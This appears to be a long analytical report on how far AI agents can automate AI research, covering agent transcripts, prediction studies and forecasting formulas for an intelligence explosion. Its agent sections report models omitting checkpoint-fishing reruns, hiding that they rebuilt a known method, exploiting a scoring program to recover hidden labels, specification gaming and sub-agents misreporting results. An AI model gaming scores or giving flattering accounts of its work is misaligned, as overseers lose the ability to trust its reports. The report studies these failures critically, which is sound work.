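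The trial is a reason to treat self-reported speedups as too high, but not to divide them all by 1.49. It is also a reason for caution about older accounts, because the developers had just finished the work and were still wrong about whether a tool had helped. A researcher who explains years later, without an ablation, how much an idea contributed to a breakthrough is making a similar comparison with less evidence.

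A second measurement of the gap between self-reported and measured speedups would be more useful than a better formula. METR suggests that a future survey could actually take away some respondents' AI tools for a month to learn what access is worth to them. If investigators also asked those respondents beforehand how much less they expected to produce, they could compare the predictions with actual output.

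## AI agents as researchers: write-ups, transcripts and judgement

When an AI agent does the research, the software that runs it saves a *transcript* of every command, result and passage of reasoning. The agent also writes a report, which investigators can check against the transcript, so they don't have to rely on a researcher's memory of what happened.

An agent's transcript records its failures automatically, and human researchers rarely leave such a complete record. Krebs wrote down his experiments but not his reasons, and Marin's engineers wrote down only what they thought was worth recording. Investigators can also rerun the same agent with different information, which they can't do with a human inventor.

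The commands and scores in a transcript show what the agent did. The agent's recorded reasoning, like the thinking aloud that Ericsson and Simon studied, is free of hindsight but may leave out something that influenced a choice.

### Reports that looked better than the work

Owen and Bye compared reports with transcripts in InnovationEval (October 2026), their test of whether AI models can invent a training technique as good as a human technique they hadn't seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

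Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only improvements within the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

The models' own reports gave a better impression:

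| | In the reports | What Owen and Bye found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Fable 5 mentioned them in passing, for some measures only. Sol left them out. | Both models had recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 called them "purely to fish for better checkpoints". |
| The new mechanism | A detailed description | It did little. |
| Earlier work | Hardly any credit | The models' reasoning showed that they had built on it. |

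Repeating a run can make a useless method look good because training involves chance. Suppose such a method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of one point between runs. The best of five runs will then average about 51.2, and the best of twenty about 51.9. An agent that reports only its best run will seem to have made progress.

Owen and Bye say the reports weren't directly untrue, and they can't tell whether the models were cheating or confused. The omissions resemble those in human papers, which also tend to leave out failed runs and unpublished borrowing. But we can't assume the gap is the same size for human authors, who have reputations to lose and colleagues who saw the work.

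### Knowing the idea beforehand

The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its report didn't mention SDPO, but the transcript shows that it searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and presented as its main novelty a change that contributed little. In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of these runs matched the published result.

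If the idea had been the only obstacle, the models that knew it should have succeeded. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck too. Fable 5.1's failure illustrates this, because several bad results could come from either a wrong method or a bug in the code. The models may also have lacked something that the inventors knew but didn't publish, just as readers of the PPO paper lacked details until Engstrom and colleagues examined the code.

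The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because it uses SDPO, a human project that worked. It leaves out human teams that spent as much computing time on other ideas and found nothing, so the 15% doesn't compare the models with a typical team.

Even newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. These tasks didn't involve inventing a training method, so the result can't replace a new round of InnovationEval. That round would need a more recent technique, because the newest models have probably been trained on text about SDPO as well. Older scores may soon be out of date, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving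 rapidly*, add that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### A problem with a clear score

Anthropic had published a far better result in April 2026. The problem was how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a stand-in for it, in which a weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. They score a method by how much of the gap between the two models it closes:

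gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% right has recovered half of the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four known methods from other researchers and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents working in parallel then recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the agents were free to invent their own methods.

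The agents could also submit answers to a scoring program as often as they liked, and some exploited this. One trick was to train with many random starting points, keep the model that scored best by luck and use it to train the next. Another was to change a single answer and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

They therefore tried two of the agents' methods on other data. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but the second failed on coding. They then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it added half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. That method had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment, so it wasn't the one that recovered 97%. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted too little information from the larger model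 and could do better. But the method may work less well in larger models, as several optimizers did.

A clear score lets an agent learn from each attempt without judging whether the result matters. A score isn't enough by itself, since InnovationEval had one too. The weak-to-strong agents also had experiments that took less than two hours each and weak existing methods to beat. People had chosen the problem, built the score and given each agent a different direction to explore. Agents without assigned directions converged on a few kinds of method and did worse.

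The agents searched by informed trial and error. They did better without a fixed workflow because they could test a doubtful assumption in a small experiment before starting a full run. When a run failed, they could read the training logs and fix the settings instead of dropping the idea. Wen and colleagues also found that many principled-sounding ideas didn't work, and that agents succeeded in many directions where the researchers had expected failure.

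Scored tasks also reward small adjustments. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a race to train an image-recognition program quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made most of their gains by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, while Fable introduced some new ideas.

### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and separate credits for GPUs. Those researchers graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

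The agents did all the engineering themselves, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas, but they ran into trouble afterwards. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, abandoned all of them within 14 hours after weak tests, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. AI reviewers kept criticising the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Thinking of a reasonable idea was evidently easier than deciding whether a failed test had refuted it. Human accounts of discovery contain little about such decisions because they omit abandoned ideas.

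Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents' papers hid or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with attractive claims but dropped them when the data didn't support them. Assistant agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. The task may explain part of the difference, since a lucky run raises a score but does less to persuade an expert reviewer. The two studies also used different models, so they don't establish how far agents' reports can be trusted in general.

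Twelve of the study's co-authors wrote down predictions before seeing any results. Eleven answered a question about whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and nine wrongly expected that they would. Without this record, some of them might now believe they had always known engineering would be the easy part.

Two projects are a small sample, although a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of them failed in similar ways. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which could have affected their grading. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected ratings of AI-generated ideas from 6,749 scientists, mostly in the life and social sciences, and found that they favoured ideas similar to their own. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that members of their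 core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested judgement on a smaller scale. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers took a detour during a session with Claude in early 2026. It showed various models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

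Anthropic warns that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because it picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better. Imagine a researcher who goes wrong in one decision out of ten. A model might beat the researcher in 64% of those cases but in only 20% of the others. Over all decisions it would win

0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% ≈ 24%

so a model can do well on this test and still have much worse judgement than the researcher. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because the models faced the same moments, though with 129 cases chance alone could shift either figure by about eight points.

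Another problem is that the judge knew how the research had ended. Fischhoff's students rated different facts as relevant depending on which outcome they had read, and Claude may have a similar bias. The judge could also see that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody carried out the model's step, so any trouble it would have caused remained unknown.

### Predicting which idea will work

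A cleaner test uses ideas whose results are known but hidden from the judges. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and removed the results from the descriptions. The judges had to say which method had performed better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The team recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each pair.

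| Who predicted | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs | 45 | 64.4% |
| The same system | 1,585 | 77% |
| The same system, on unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

The experts' majority vote did no better than chance, but with only 45 pairs, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. The AI system got just seven more of the same pairs right. Its result on unpublished ideas, 21 correct out of 33, is also compatible with guessing, while the 77% figure is much more certain.

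The figure for the best experts isn't evidence that some people have better taste, because Wen and colleagues chose the best expert on each topic by the scores on these same pairs. If five people guess by tossing coins over nine pairs, the average number per topic, the luckiest of them will get about 69% right. The experts also agreed with their own majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time.

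Models without special training, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing either. Training on earlier results let a model predict the winners better than chance, but only when it answered without giving reasons. A version trained to write out its reasoning first did no better than guessing, with 48% right. This may be because it learned from reasoning it had produced when it was still guessing.

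Citation counts are another possible test of taste. Leading models from late 2025 were poor at ranking 38 reinforcement-learning papers by how quickly they had gathered citations. But citations also depend on fame and good timing, so this result is weaker evidence about whether a model can recognise a method that works.

### What poor prediction does to stories of insight

If experts can't tell which of two plausible methods will win, an inventor's good reason for choosing the winner explains little about why it won, because the team behind the losing method usually had a good reason too. Even if the inventor remembers the reasoning correctly and it did prompt the experiment, a forecaster can't conclude that such reasoning picks winners more often than chance.

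Researchers' insight may still be useful even though the experts predicted poorly. The experts were reading short descriptions of other people's ideas, while inventors have often spent months on a problem and seen early results. The test also included only methods that had made it into a paper. A researcher who can discard 95 bad ideas out of 100 but can't rank the remaining five would save a laboratory a lot of computing time, yet would get only about half of these pairs right.

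The trained system's 77% also counts against the view that success is mostly luck, since the descriptions must have contained useful information about which method would win. The experts missed that information in nine minutes, though they might have found it with more time. These results don't affect claims about the source of a gain, because ablations can test those whether or not anyone predicted the result.

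Prediction would be valuable mainly because failures are expensive. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes submitting three papers written entirely by an AI system to a conference workshop, where one scored high enough for acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and people had picked the most promising work at each stage. According to Wen and colleagues, the three papers came from 256 candidates.

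### Agents and human inventors

AI agents don't necessarily make discoveries the way people did. If agents failed to rediscover attention, that wouldn't prove that Bahdanau had a rare insight, because the agents might have failed for unrelated reasons. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, for example, stopped with most of their money unspent, although they could check the balance at any time.

Agents' strengths also depend on how developers trained them. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests that how good language models are at discovery, compared with people, may vary by field, partly because developers have spent more on training for some fields than for others. If developers train models mostly on tasks that are scored automatically, agents will make more of their discoveries on such tasks, even if human researchers made theirs elsewhere. Transcripts are therefore much better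 evidence about what agents can do next than about how people made past breakthroughs.

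## What the evidence changes in estimates of automated AI research

Transcripts can show what AI agents are able to do, but a forecast also needs assumptions about how much those abilities would speed up research. Forecasters write these assumptions as numbers in a formula, and several depend on what researchers believe about their own work.

### The share of the work that AI can do

Suppose AI can do a share p of the work on a project, and does it s times as fast as people. If the project used to take a year, the part left to people takes 1 − p years and the automated part takes p/s years, so

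speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share automated, p | Automated part 10 times as fast | Automated part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

When p, the share of research work that AI can do, is 60%, faster AI hardly helps, because the work left to people takes up nearly all the time. Small errors in p matter a great deal when it is close to 100%. For example, raising p from 95% to 99% raises the limit on the overall speedup from 20 times to 100 times.

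p is a share of time, while most accounts of breakthroughs are about credit. These accounts are therefore a poor basis for choosing a high p if breakthroughs came from trial and error, or a low p if they came from rare insights.

Consider an invented project that takes 100 days. The team spends 5 days choosing what to try, 55 writing and fixing code, and 40 waiting for experiments to finish. The leader later tells an interviewer that the choice of idea decided everything, which may well be true. Another leader, whose team spent its days in exactly the same way, says they just tried things until something worked. If AI does the coding ten times as fast and nothing else changes, p is 0.55 and both projects speed up by a factor of

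1 / (0.45 + 0.055) ≈ 2.0

The researchers Owen interviewed likewise valued planning highly but seemed to spend little of their day on it.

Once AI does part of the work, people also have to spend time checking the results. If checking takes 5% of the original project time, the speed-up at p = 95% falls from 6.9 to 5.1. A history can at best give the length of each task, so the forecaster still has to guess which tasks future AI systems will be able to do.

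### Replacing experiments with thought

In the invented project, 40 days went on waiting for experiments. More researchers, human or artificial, might shorten the wait by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is high, a company can make up for a shortage of chips with more thought. If σ is near zero, it needs the two in fixed proportions. The usual formula for research output is the *constant-elasticity production function*

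F = [a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is compute for experiments, L is research labour from people or AI, and a is the weight on compute. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, this simplifies to

F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

If K and L both start at 1, output is 1. If labour then grows without limit while compute stays the same, 0.5/L shrinks to zero and output rises to 1/0.5 = 2. Unlimited AI labour would at most double the output of research. Other elasticities give very different limits:

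| Elasticity, σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 29 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | No limit |

An elasticity below 1 always implies a limit, but the limit can be high. The equal weights are also only an assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a weight of one third, the limit at σ = 0.5 falls from 2 to 1.5.

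In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. If companies respond by using much more compute per employee, compute and employees are probably good substitutes. They estimated σ = 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee.

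But if researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the ones they plan to release, each experiment also needed more compute as models grew. A company with a thousand times the compute and models a thousand times as large can run no more of these experiments than before. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-size experiments instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same 27 data points therefore imply that extra labour could speed up research without limit or not at all, depending on which measure is used.

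The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. They warn that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it makes the number of near-full-size experiments constant by assumption. According to a later estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 R&D compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Assuming the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed the same over the years, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

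A forecaster must therefore decide whether ideas need testing near full scale. Most of the evidence on this comes from researchers' accounts, such as Alex Paino's remark that many innovations look good only at small scale. Later work hasn't settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and leaves the elasticity out of its own calculation.

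Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but for substitution between research tasks. If researchers can partly make up for a scarce task by doing more of the others, the limit on the speed-up rises from 1/(1 − p) to

(1/(1 − p))^(1/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.61, the limit rises from 2.5 to about 10 for p = 60%, and from 20 to about 2,200 for p = 95%. Reaching these limits would take unlimited AI labour. The value 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy, and similar models base their values of σ on how easily machines replace workers in general. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

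### Returns to research effort

None of these formulas allows for ideas becoming harder to find. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines whether automated research could overcome this difficulty. The key number is r, the number of times algorithms double in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles.

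Suppose AI has taken over all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips. When its algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. More exactly, each takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table uses central estimates of r that Tadepalli lists, and assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months:

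| Evidence | r | Time for the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 21 months |
| Tadepalli's own estimate | 1.07 | 10 months |
| Computer vision, two estimates | 1.2 and 1.26 | 7 to 8 months |
| Language models | 1.89 | 3 months |

Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4 and conclude that progress could keep accelerating without more chips. Training a model from scratch takes months and many experiments are expensive, but they think there may be ways around both obstacles.

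These estimates come from measured trends rather than interviews, but they still depend on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli divides the growth of efficiency, 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, by the growth of staff at leading companies, 0.86, and gets 1.07. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also counts compute as research effort and assumes that total effort triples each year, a logarithmic rate of 1.10. Dividing 0.92 by 1.10 gives 0.84, so progress would slow down rather than accelerate. The choice between these measures depends on whether discoveries come from people alone or from people and experiments together, and researchers' accounts disagree about that.

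How efficiency is measured matters even more. Tadepalli pools four estimates. The one based on the falling price of running models would by itself give an r of 1.36, and the trend Ho and colleagues fitted to old models would give 1.15. The gains Gundlach and colleagues found independent of scale would give only 0.10. In simulations that varied all the inputs, AI progress became self-sustaining in 49% of cases, a figure Tadepalli warns is not a probability. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about this outcome, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%.

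### Where judgement enters the models

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, extends this work. It estimates that algorithms could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient after full automation before reaching a limit. Davidson and Houlden gave each parameter a *log-uniform* distribution, in which every doubling within a chosen range is equally likely. Their range for r was 0.4 to 3.6, so the chance that r exceeds 1 is

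ln 3.6 / ln(3.6/0.4) ≈ 58%

If the range had started at 0.2, the chance would have been 44%. The data don't determine exactly where such a range should end, so the result depends partly on the modellers' judgement. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

The AI Futures Project's forecast for *AI 2027* relies on judgement more directly. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* explains that the forecast depends less on r and more on estimates of how long human researchers would take to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. If AI makes research ten times as fast, work that would have taken them 20 years takes two, and work that would have taken 60 takes six. Nobody has seen such a project, so this is the sort of question that Ericsson and Simon thought people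 could not answer from memory.

*AI 2027* also treats *research taste* as important. In the production function, better taste has the same effect as more chips. If AI's choices halve the number of experiments needed, K rises from 1 to 2, and the limit at σ = 0.5 rises from 2 to 4. A model without taste can have strange implications. Tadepalli notes that the standard growth model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. But few measurements of taste exist, and the estimates from Forethought's interviews were too far apart to be much help.

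| Input | Usual source | Dependence on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work automated, p | Task lists, staff ratings | High |
| Speed of the automated part, s | Benchmarks, timed tasks, staff estimates | Moderate |
| Labour for compute, σ | Four companies' spending | High, because the data fit opposite answers |
| Returns to effort, r | Efficiency trends and staff numbers | Moderate |
| Value of better taste | Interviews, a few small tests | High |
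| Time needed without AI's help | Forecasters' estimates | Almost complete |

One published calculation uses a staff poll to estimate how much AI speeds up research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit, and its staff reported that their output had increased fourfold. This implies a gain of about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09. The staff probably overestimated their gain, but correcting for that would only put the figure further below 15%.

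The timing of the gain could change this result. If all of it had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have added 4^(1/8) − 1 ≈ 19%, which is above the threshold. A single poll can't show when the gain came, but repeating it after each new model might.

### Is incremental progress enough?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI research rarely depends on "eureka!" moments. Ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI is now good at this kind of work. Progress at large scale therefore depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly.

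If each improvement counts equally, the records support this. In the nanoGPT speedrun, most of the gain came from borrowed ideas and tools, and inventions were rare. Weighting improvements by size changes the result, because the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule account for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. The smaller changes improved efficiency 2.6-fold in 11 years, or about 9% a year. Even if AI made such changes ten times as fast, and they got no harder to find, efficiency would rise only 2.4-fold a year. The true figure may be higher, because this estimate leaves out better data and many inventions that nobody tested. But incremental work has looked productive partly because compute was growing, and it might achieve much less without new chips.

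Incremental work isn't necessarily easy to automate either. Claude agents excelled in the weak-to-strong experiment, but the agents in InnovationEval fell far short of the human technique, even though both tasks had a clear score.

Anthropic itself raises the obvious objection that choosing what to work on matters most, and people still do that. Kirgis and colleagues' agents support the objection, since they managed the engineering but judged ideas badly. There is less support for the idea that a few people are exceptionally good at choosing ideas that will succeed. Experts did no better than chance at predicting which of two published methods would work, and similar work appeared within months of most famous breakthroughs. Judgement during a project therefore seems to matter more than a brilliant choice at the start, although inventors' accounts mostly describe the start.

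Anthropic replies that even if Claude never acquires good taste, people could direct far more work than before, because setting directions is only a "single-digit fraction" of the total. Under the formula, the maximum speed-up could then be anywhere from about 11 times, if people must still do 9% of the work, to 100 times, if they must do 1%. The fraction may also grow, because a company that runs ten times as many experiments has more results to judge.

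Others think compute is the main limit, and Anthropic accepts that chips or energy could slow progress before a lack of intelligence does. Surveys, regressions and re-run experiments strongly support the view that compute produced much of the past gain. Automated research also needs compute to test ideas, though, and most of this evidence is about training, so it is much weaker support for claims about how many experiments a discovery needs. AlexNet's inventors and the weak-to-strong agents succeeded with small experiments, but that doesn't prove that small experiments are enough for today's largest models, where a promising idea may fail only at full size.

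### Facts that fit every view

Toner and colleagues describe four ways that automation might unfold:

- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more of the research, and soon overcomes each remaining obstacle.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over more and more of the research, but the extra effort brings too little improvement to keep progress going.
- **Amdahl's law:** some tasks stay out of AI's reach and limit the speed of everything else.
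- **Expanding pie:** progress may be fast, but it keeps creating new tasks that only people can do.

The explosion and fizzle scenarios differ mainly in r. In the Amdahl's law scenario, p stops rising before it reaches 100%, and in the expanding pie scenario, p falls whenever new tasks appear.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. This figure is compatible with all four scenarios. People who expect an explosion will see it as a step towards full automation, while those who expect a fizzle can say that writing code never limited progress. Under Amdahl's law, AI has done the easy part first. In the expanding pie, engineers have moved on to reviewing code and directing agents.

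AI models' difficulty using a mouse and keyboard is just as ambiguous, since it could reflect limited general intelligence or only a fault in the software around the models. Toner and colleagues add that when no bottleneck has appeared, it is hard to know whether none exists or one hasn't yet begun to matter.

Some results might still change people's minds. METR (2025) asked eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting, and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records on other subjects, whether AI progress would triple in speed for some two-year period before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' 8%. When they imagined that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. When they imagined that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a tripling more likely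 than not, but some superforecasters remained far more sceptical. With only 18 participants, this is only weak evidence that a demonstrated result would bring the two groups closer together than expert testimony would.

### Measurements that depend less on testimony

A better estimate of p would start with a list of what researchers do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes one with more than 60 tasks in six categories. It also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human help). Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and expects the list to need updating as the work changes.

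Such a list also needs to include the hours researchers spend on each task. If AI could do 40 of 60 tasks but those took only a tenth of researchers' time, p would be 10%, not 67%. Anthropic has catalogued 378 categories of its own work and weighted them by staff time, but Tadepalli notes that it published only the overall shares, so nobody outside the company can check or reuse the ratings.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, only two of which are primarily surveys. Three of the others bear on the disputed inputs. Time-tracking software would record how researchers spend their hours, which would help to estimate p. A breakdown of compute use would separate experiments from training and from running AI agents. The share of research spending that goes to compute rather than staff pay might rise as AI replaces labour, but it would also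 rise if a company bought chips for a larger training run. The paper therefore recommends using several measures together, and suggests that companies report some of them confidentially to governments, since the figures could reveal commercial secrets.

The little that companies publish now is hard to use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so the starting share must have been 1% or less, but the current share could be anything from a tiny fraction to nearly all of the total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks companies to publish the actual shares.

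Tadepalli estimates the growth of p without asking researchers, by assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. METR has measured how this length grows and how long people take on the same test tasks. On the central estimate, each doubling of the length removes 60% of the work that people still do, so after four doublings people would do 2.6% of the work they do today. At the low end of the estimates, each doubling removes 30%, and 24% would remain after four. This method does not rely on researchers' memories, but it assumes that METR's test tasks resemble real research and that length is what makes research hard.

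To measure σ, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though varying the amount of AI labour instead would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers and the same compute, or with twice the compute and the same researchers. Their answers would still be opinions about something that hadn't happened, but the question would at least specify the amount of compute, which AI Impacts' question did not.

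Companies' decisions may also provide evidence about AI's research taste. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing how much compute a company gives to experiments designed by AI and to those designed mainly by people. A research director can express confidence in AI's judgement in an interview without giving anything up, but giving its experiments a large share of the chips leaves fewer for other work.

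### A worked range

The table below combines these inputs and varies only those that depend most on researchers' accounts. The assumptions are that the automated part of the work runs ten times as fast as before, that labour and compute have equal weights, and that the company has no more compute than it would have had without AI research. "Doubled taste" means that AI's judgement halves the number of experiments needed. The elasticities are the 0.5 used earlier and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, with the negative one rounded to zero.

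| Share automated and taste | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, same taste | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 95%, same taste | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 60%, doubled taste | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 95%, doubled taste | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

For example, with 95% automated, the same taste and σ = 0.5, labour becomes 6.9 times as productive and

F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/6.9) ≈ 1.7

Depending on these choices, ten years of ordinary progress in algorithms would take anywhere from ten years to 2.4.

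None of the 12 combinations would triple the speed of AI progress as a whole. METR's question counted growth in compute as well as better algorithms, and on Ho and colleagues' figures, compute supplied about 58% of the combined growth. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms would have to improve 5.8 times as fast for the total to triple:

0.58 + 0.42 × 5.8 ≈ 3.0

However, the table covers only the initial speed-up. If r is above 1 and AI eventually does all the research, the speed-up will grow. AI may also work far more than ten times as fast as people. If the automated part took no time, the highest figure would rise from 4.2 to 9.2.

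The table also suggests measuring σ, how far thought can replace experiments, before refining estimates of p, the share of the work AI can do. If σ is close to zero, it makes no difference whether AI can do 60% or 95% of the work, because experiments limit progress in both cases.
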